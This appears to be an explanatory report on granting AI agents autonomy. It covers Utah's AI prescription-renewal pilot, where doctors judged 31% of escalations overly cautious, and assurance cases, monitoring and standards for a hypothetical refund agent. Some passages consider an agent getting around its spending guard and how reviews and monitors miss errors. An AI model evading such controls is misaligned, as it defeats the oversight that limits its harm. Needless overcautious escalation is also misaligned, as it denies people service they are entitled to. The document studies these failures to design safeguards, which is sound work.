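Utah is trying a staged handover of prescription renewals. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched an AI system there that handles renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then either recommends renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

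Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to review the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase and will also use random sampling in the third.

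Fierce Healthcare reports these results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests the system recommended for renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals the first doctor agreed with | 91% |
| Recommended renewals the first or second doctor agreed with | 97% |
| Clinical escalations that doctors considered overly cautious | 31% |

The figures are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. The doctors worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. A second doctor looked at a renewal only if the first had questioned it, so the second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement with the system. The doctors also judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so its summary might have looked fine even if it had failed to ask about a new heart medicine. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous,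 a review of 250 patients with one renewal each would have a 22 percent chance of including a dangerous one.

Doctronic also says its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2 percent of the time (Fortune, 2026). According to the company's proposal to the state, that number comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which didn't measure renewals. The system's treatment plans agreed with the doctors' in 99.2 percent of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed with theirs in 81 percent.

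After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. In a later presentation to its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, the state said that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that one drug had come off the list.

Utah relies on judgment to decide when to restore human review or stop its Doctronic pilot. The medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because doctors were still reviewing every refill. The state can cancel the pilot at any time or change it if the system misses safety benchmarks. For the first two phases, the proposal lists what Doctronic must measure, such as agreement with doctors, but doesn't set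 minimum levels that would trigger a return to full review.

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. One of Doctronic's founders has said that, in response to the overcautious escalations, the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That might well help patients, but the results from the first five months would then come from a somewhat different system than the one in use. By October, Utah also had pilots with three other companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

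### Managing agents like new employees

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts don't oppose this, but want AI to meet standards like those for doctors, who train for years before they practise alone. Utah's presentation to the medical board lists a "digital residency" as one idea for long-term regulation.

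The retailer could reason in the same way. Shops have employed clerks for centuries without verifying them, since nobody can inspect a clerk's brain or list every message she might misunderstand. They train new clerks, watch them closely for a few weeks, limit how much they can refund, and audit them afterwards. An agent that reads free text and uses judgment has more in common with a clerk than with the rules engine, so perhaps the retailer should manage it like a clerk.

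Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) develop the comparison in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a short paper that proposes ideas and reports no experiments. They look for equivalents in agents of twelve standard causes of human error. The equivalent of fatigue, for example, is a task that requires more information than the agent can process. They also contrast two ways to deal with mistakes. The *person approach* is to blame and retrain the individual, while the *system approach* is to accept that mistakes will happen and design the surroundings so that mistakes do less harm. Bellay and colleagues want developers to use the system approach as well as training models. They don't suggest giving up verification, and one reason they recommend restricted languages for agents' inputs and outputs is that outside software can check them.

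The most obvious problem with the comparison is that copies of an agent share the same flaws. However, this also means that a trial of one copy gives the retailer evidence about all of them, and one correction applies to every copy.

Audits that are frequent enough for people may also be far too infrequent for agents. A clerk with a bad habit handles about 1,200 requests between weekly audits, while an agent with the same habit that runs the whole desk handles more than 19,000.

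An agent also bears no liability. A clerk who steals can lose her job and go to prison, and this discourages other clerks, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. The difference is smaller for honest mistakes, which the employer usually pays for whether a clerk or an agent makes them. Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, who points out that courts have not yet settled who is liable when such a system does harm.

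These objections affect some management practices more than others. Refund limits and second signatures work regardless of the character of the person or agent they restrain. Probation depends on someone who has done well for three months behaving much the same way in the fourth. A clerk usually will, but a model update can replace the agent overnight and give the new version the same permissions. The retailer would then have to put the new version on probation.

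## Assurance cases and standards

Once the retailer has built the guard, tested the agent and planned the staged handover, its finance director still has to decide whether this work justifies letting the agent pay refunds unattended. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them, so that other people can examine the reasoning behind such a decision. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claims concern safety.

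Bloomfield and Rushby describe the argument as a hierarchy with one important claim at the top. Each step derives a claim from smaller subclaims or directly from evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment. For example, 3,000 test runs without a severe failure support the subclaim that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails severely, but only if the testers drew the requests at random and the oracle was right. The case has to include those conditions, and a reader who doubts one can see which claims depend on it.

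### Finding the claims

The claims come from hazard analysis. Asking what would happen if each output were wrong, late or absent finds many hazards, but it can miss those that arise between components that all work as designed. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to harm in some circumstances. At the refund desk the method would go like this:

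1. List the losses to prevent, such as money paid to fraudsters or destroyed order records.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. The agent sends commands to the payment service through the guard, and staff can stop the agent.
3. For each command, ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

STPA uses four standard questions for the third step. The answers for the command "issue a refund" might be:

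| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when it should | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing |
| The agent gives it when it should not | All 2,600 buyers of a kettle get a refund |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The money leaves before the identity check |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Refunds continue after staff have suspended them |

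The same questions apply to the staff's command to stop the agent. If staff give the command three weeks late, the retailer may lose a lot of money even if every component worked. The assurance case therefore needs a claim about how quickly staff react.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a learned system that monitors prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology interacted with people and institutions. But no method finds every hazard, and an assurance case contains no evidence about hazards its authors overlooked.

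### A case for the refund agent

For the trial in which the agent handles about 40 requests a day and the guard limits its refunds to $2,000 a day, the top claim is that losses above $100,000 from a single cause will occur less than once in ten years.

The agent would handle about 146,000 requests in that time. Testing alone would require about 440,000 runs without such a loss, or 30 years of the trial's traffic, so the case has to depend mostly on limits to the damage. The retailer could lose more than $100,000 in three ways:

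- The agent pays wrong refunds that the guard allows. At $2,000 a day, this takes more than 50 days.
- Money leaves without an effective check, because the guard has a fault or the agent finds a way around it.
- The agent causes a loss without paying anything. If it promised a free $38 kettle in every reply, the promises would exceed $100,000 after 66 days.

Five subclaims address these possibilities:

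| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail | Doubt an assessor should raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard:** the agent's refunds never exceed $2,000 a day | Inspection and proof of the guard's code, and tests with simultaneous requests | Every payment goes through the guard | Who can raise the limit, and would they have to revise the case? |
| **Permissions:** the agent has no other way to pay money, and can't erase or read records in bulk | A list of every tool and password it can reach, and a test with a planted password | The list is complete | What does each password really allow? |
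| **Testing:** fewer than one run in 1,000 produces a promise or payment that the policy forbids | 3,000 random runs without one | The test requests resemble real ones | Would the oracle have recognised an invented promise? |
| **Review:** staff notice a recurring error within 30 days | Checks of a random 10 percent of runs, and results on planted errors | Reviewers can recognise the error | Which errors look correct on the reviewer's screen? |
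| **Monitoring:** somebody stops the agent within a day of an alarm | Drills, and a daily comparison of refunds with returned goods | A serious fault sets off an alarm | Who can stop the agent on a Saturday night, and has anyone tried? |

The guard and the permissions matter most. If both subclaims are true, wrong refunds can't cost more than $2,000 a day, and staff have weeks to notice a problem. Testing contributes less because the agent handles about 14,600 requests a year, so a limit of one in 1,000 still allows about 15 forbidden promises or payments a year. That is tolerable only if each one costs little.

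The review subclaim looks extremely strong in theory. Suppose a fault causes ten wrong refunds a day. Staff check one refund in ten and miss 30 percent of the errors in those they check, so they have a 7 percent chance of catching each wrong refund. The chance that they miss all 300 wrong refunds in a month is 0.93^300, or about one in three billion.

An assessor should distrust this number because it assumes that staff catch or miss each error independently. If fraudsters send convincing photographs of broken kettles, the staff may approve all 300 refunds. An assessor who sees a 2 percent chance of such a fraud in the coming year should put the chance of failure at about 2 percent. For the same reason, monitoring should use different information from review. Checking the warehouse's records, for example, could reveal that the kettles never came back.

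### Cases written to win approval

The retailer's project team will probably write the assurance case, and it wants to launch the agent. People who favour a conclusion tend to collect evidence that supports it, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The safety case made the aircraft seem safer even though it left about 40 percent of the hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

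The refund desk's top claim is also somewhat suspect because it covers only losses above $100,000. Mistakenly refunding $38 to each of 2,600 customers would cost $98,800, which falls below that threshold. The team may have just picked a round number, but the assessor should ask for a second claim about losses above, say, $20,000.

The best remedy is to make somebody responsible for arguing against the case. Bloomfield and Rushby favour Assurance 2.0, their approach in which a strong case must be *indefeasible*, meaning that new information should be unlikely to overturn it. Assessors work towards this by examining arguments against each claim as well as for it. At the retailer, a second team could try to write a case that the agent *will* lose more than $100,000 this year. The retailer would keep each objection and its answer in the document, and would launch the agent only after the serious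 objections had answers.

This works only if the second team has time, knowledge and some independence. Critics who work for the same director as the first team may hold back criticism, and those who share its background may overlook the same hazards.

### Putting a number on confidence

The finance director may want to know how confident she should be in the whole case. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the five subclaims, each 5 percent doubt could add up to a total of 25 percent, leaving as little as 75 percent confidence that all five are true. The top claim might still hold if one subclaim fails, though, because monitoring may catch an error that reviewers miss.

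It is more useful to add up the ways to lose the money. Suppose the assessor estimates these chances for the coming year:

| Way to lose more than $100,000 | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds within the limit continue unnoticed | 2% |
| The guard fails or the agent gets around it | 3% |
| The agent causes a loss without paying a refund | 4% |
| Total, at most | 9% |

The total is an upper limit regardless of how the three possibilities are related. "Less than once in ten years" corresponds to a chance of slightly under 10 percent a year, so at 9 percent the claim barely holds. If another assessor puts the last chance at 6 percent instead of 4, the total rises to 11 percent and no longer supports the claim, and the retailer can't determine by experiment which assessor is right.

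Such figures are still useful for finding where the case is weakest. Here the retailer would gain most from checking what the agent promises customers, which the guard's four rules don't cover. The figures are a poor basis for a close decision. If the launch depends on the difference between 9 and 11 percent, the retailer should lower the daily limit or remove a tool instead of debating the estimate.

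### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes one version of a system. After a model update, the proof about the guard still holds, but the test results and the staff's record of catching errors may not. The retailer can record, next to each piece of evidence, the versions of the model, tools and policy it depends on, so that when one of them changes, the team can see which claims are no longer supported.

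A successful trial can also invalidate the assurance case. If the agent then takes over the whole desk, the daily limit has to rise, and the argument that staff have weeks to react no longer holds.

Data from the agent's use can strengthen an assurance case, but the absence of a disaster adds little at first. If losses above $100,000 truly occurred at a rate of one every two years, five times the limit, the retailer would still have a 61 percent chance of a first year without one. The retailer learns faster from frequent events, such as blocked refunds and errors that reviewers find, because it can soon compare how often they occur with the rates predicted in the case.

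Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This argument is weaker for an agent if each repair may introduce new faults or if the underlying language model changes every few months.

### Safety cases at an AI laboratory

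Some AI developers have begun to explore documents modelled on safety cases, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

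In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains and monitors its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees use the model and again before public release. The changes followed a July incident involving the company Hugging Face. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, so it would have undermined any safety case that relied mainly on isolation.

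The retailer could use a laboratory's safety case as evidence about the model, but it would still need its own. A laboratory such as OpenAI can't know which tools the retailer gives the agent or what the retailer's refund policy allows.

### Failure rates in engineering standards

In some industries, a standard sets how strong the top claim must be. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that the standard separates what a safety system must do from how likely it must be to do it. For the refund guard, the first requirement would be to block any refund that takes the day's total above $2,000, and the second would be a limit on how often the guard may fail to do this.

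The standard has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). itemis, a software company, lists the failure rates for each, which convert to these intervals:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if the system acts rarely | Time between dangerous failures, if it acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 114 to 1,140 years |
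| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The retailer's claim of less than one large loss in ten years is slightly too weak for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The claim may be reasonable for a shop, but an agent controlling a chemical plant would need a far stronger case.

Aviation also sets its limits according to the possible harm. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires deeper analysis for more severe failures and treats common-cause failures separately. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on this guidance, gives an average limit of one in 100,000 flight hours for "major" failures and one in a billion for catastrophic ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. An aircraft maker therefore could not rely on a learned component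 alone if its failure might bring down the aircraft.

According to itemis, the figures for safety integrity levels (SILs) cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, because nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a fault in a specification or a program. IEC 61508 deals with such faults through requirements for the development process, which become stricter at higher SILs.

Many reliability researchers would say that a program has a failure rate, because although a fault is either present or absent, the inputs that trigger it arrive by chance. Littlewood and Wright's work on the reactor shutdown software depends on this. A failure rate suits an agent even better, because the agent's behavior also varies from run to run. The requirements on the development process are much harder to apply to an agent than to a program, since the retailer played no part in developing the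 model.

The same difficulty is greater with DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The guideline does not assign a failure rate to any level. Many of the objectives concern tracing, which works for an agent's tools and guard but not for its trained model.

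### Standards for learned components

Standards bodies have started to fill this gap, though none of the following documents was written for language-model agents:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024)** covers AI in safety systems in any industry. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add them.
- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** covers AI in the safety-related electronics of road vehicles, and includes guidance on assurance arguments.
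- **The 2024 concept paper of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)** covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems.
- **ARP6983**, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, is to cover learned components in aviation. Its planned first version concerns models that developers train on labelled examples before the models enter service.

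TR 5469 is the closest to the refund desk's situation. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient, technology for which developers must supplement those standards with additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. A language model that pays refunds unattended would probably belong to the third class if safety depended on the model alone. But the report also discusses using conventional safety functions to control equipment that runs on AI, which is essentially how the guard controls the agent.

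EASA's paper describes a possible replacement for traceability, called *learning assurance*. Developers document and check the training data, the training process and the finished model, instead of tracing requirements to code. This could work for a network that a manufacturer trains to recognise runways, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model because the agent's owner usually can't see the training data.

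### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which the Act does not quantify.

A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's list of sensitive uses does not include ordinary customer service. An agent that replaced a program for deciding who receives public benefits would be high-risk. An amendment has postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028.

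One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, but the rest were still in development. The law scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

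Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that the amendment did not postpone the main transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, so a retailer with European customers generally has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI. Mills adds that an organisation that repurposes or substantially modifies a bought system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A benefits office that built its own agent on a general-purpose model might therefore have to do far more than one that bought a finished product.

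The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary guidance for organisations. In early 2026 it requested comments on the security of agents. It named three kinds of risk in the request, including damage by a model that nobody has tampered with. A mistaken bulk refund is an example. In its reply, Princeton University estimates that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure would probably need success rates between 99.9 and 99.999 percent, and states that no agent at the time came close. At the refund desk, the lower rate would allow 1,000 failures a year and the higher rate ten. The university proposes that NIST link reliability requirements to the setting, as IEC 61508 links its levels to the possible harm.

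NIST also published a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. The draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have testers report how severe the failures were. These changes would give the retailer better evidence for its testing subclaim, but would not set a maximum failure rate for a refund agent.

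Aviation has binding rules that make no exception for software or AI. In August 2024 the FAA added definitions of failure conditions in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), which describe failures by how often they may occur during the life of one aircraft or of all aircraft of a type. If an agent replaced a program in an airliner's systems, its maker would have to show that the new system met the same limits as the old one.

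The refund desk has no such regulator, but the retailer is still responsible for what its agent does. In a 2024 decision cited by Princeton University, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts, but the retailer should still assume that it may have to pay for a free kettle if its agent promises one.
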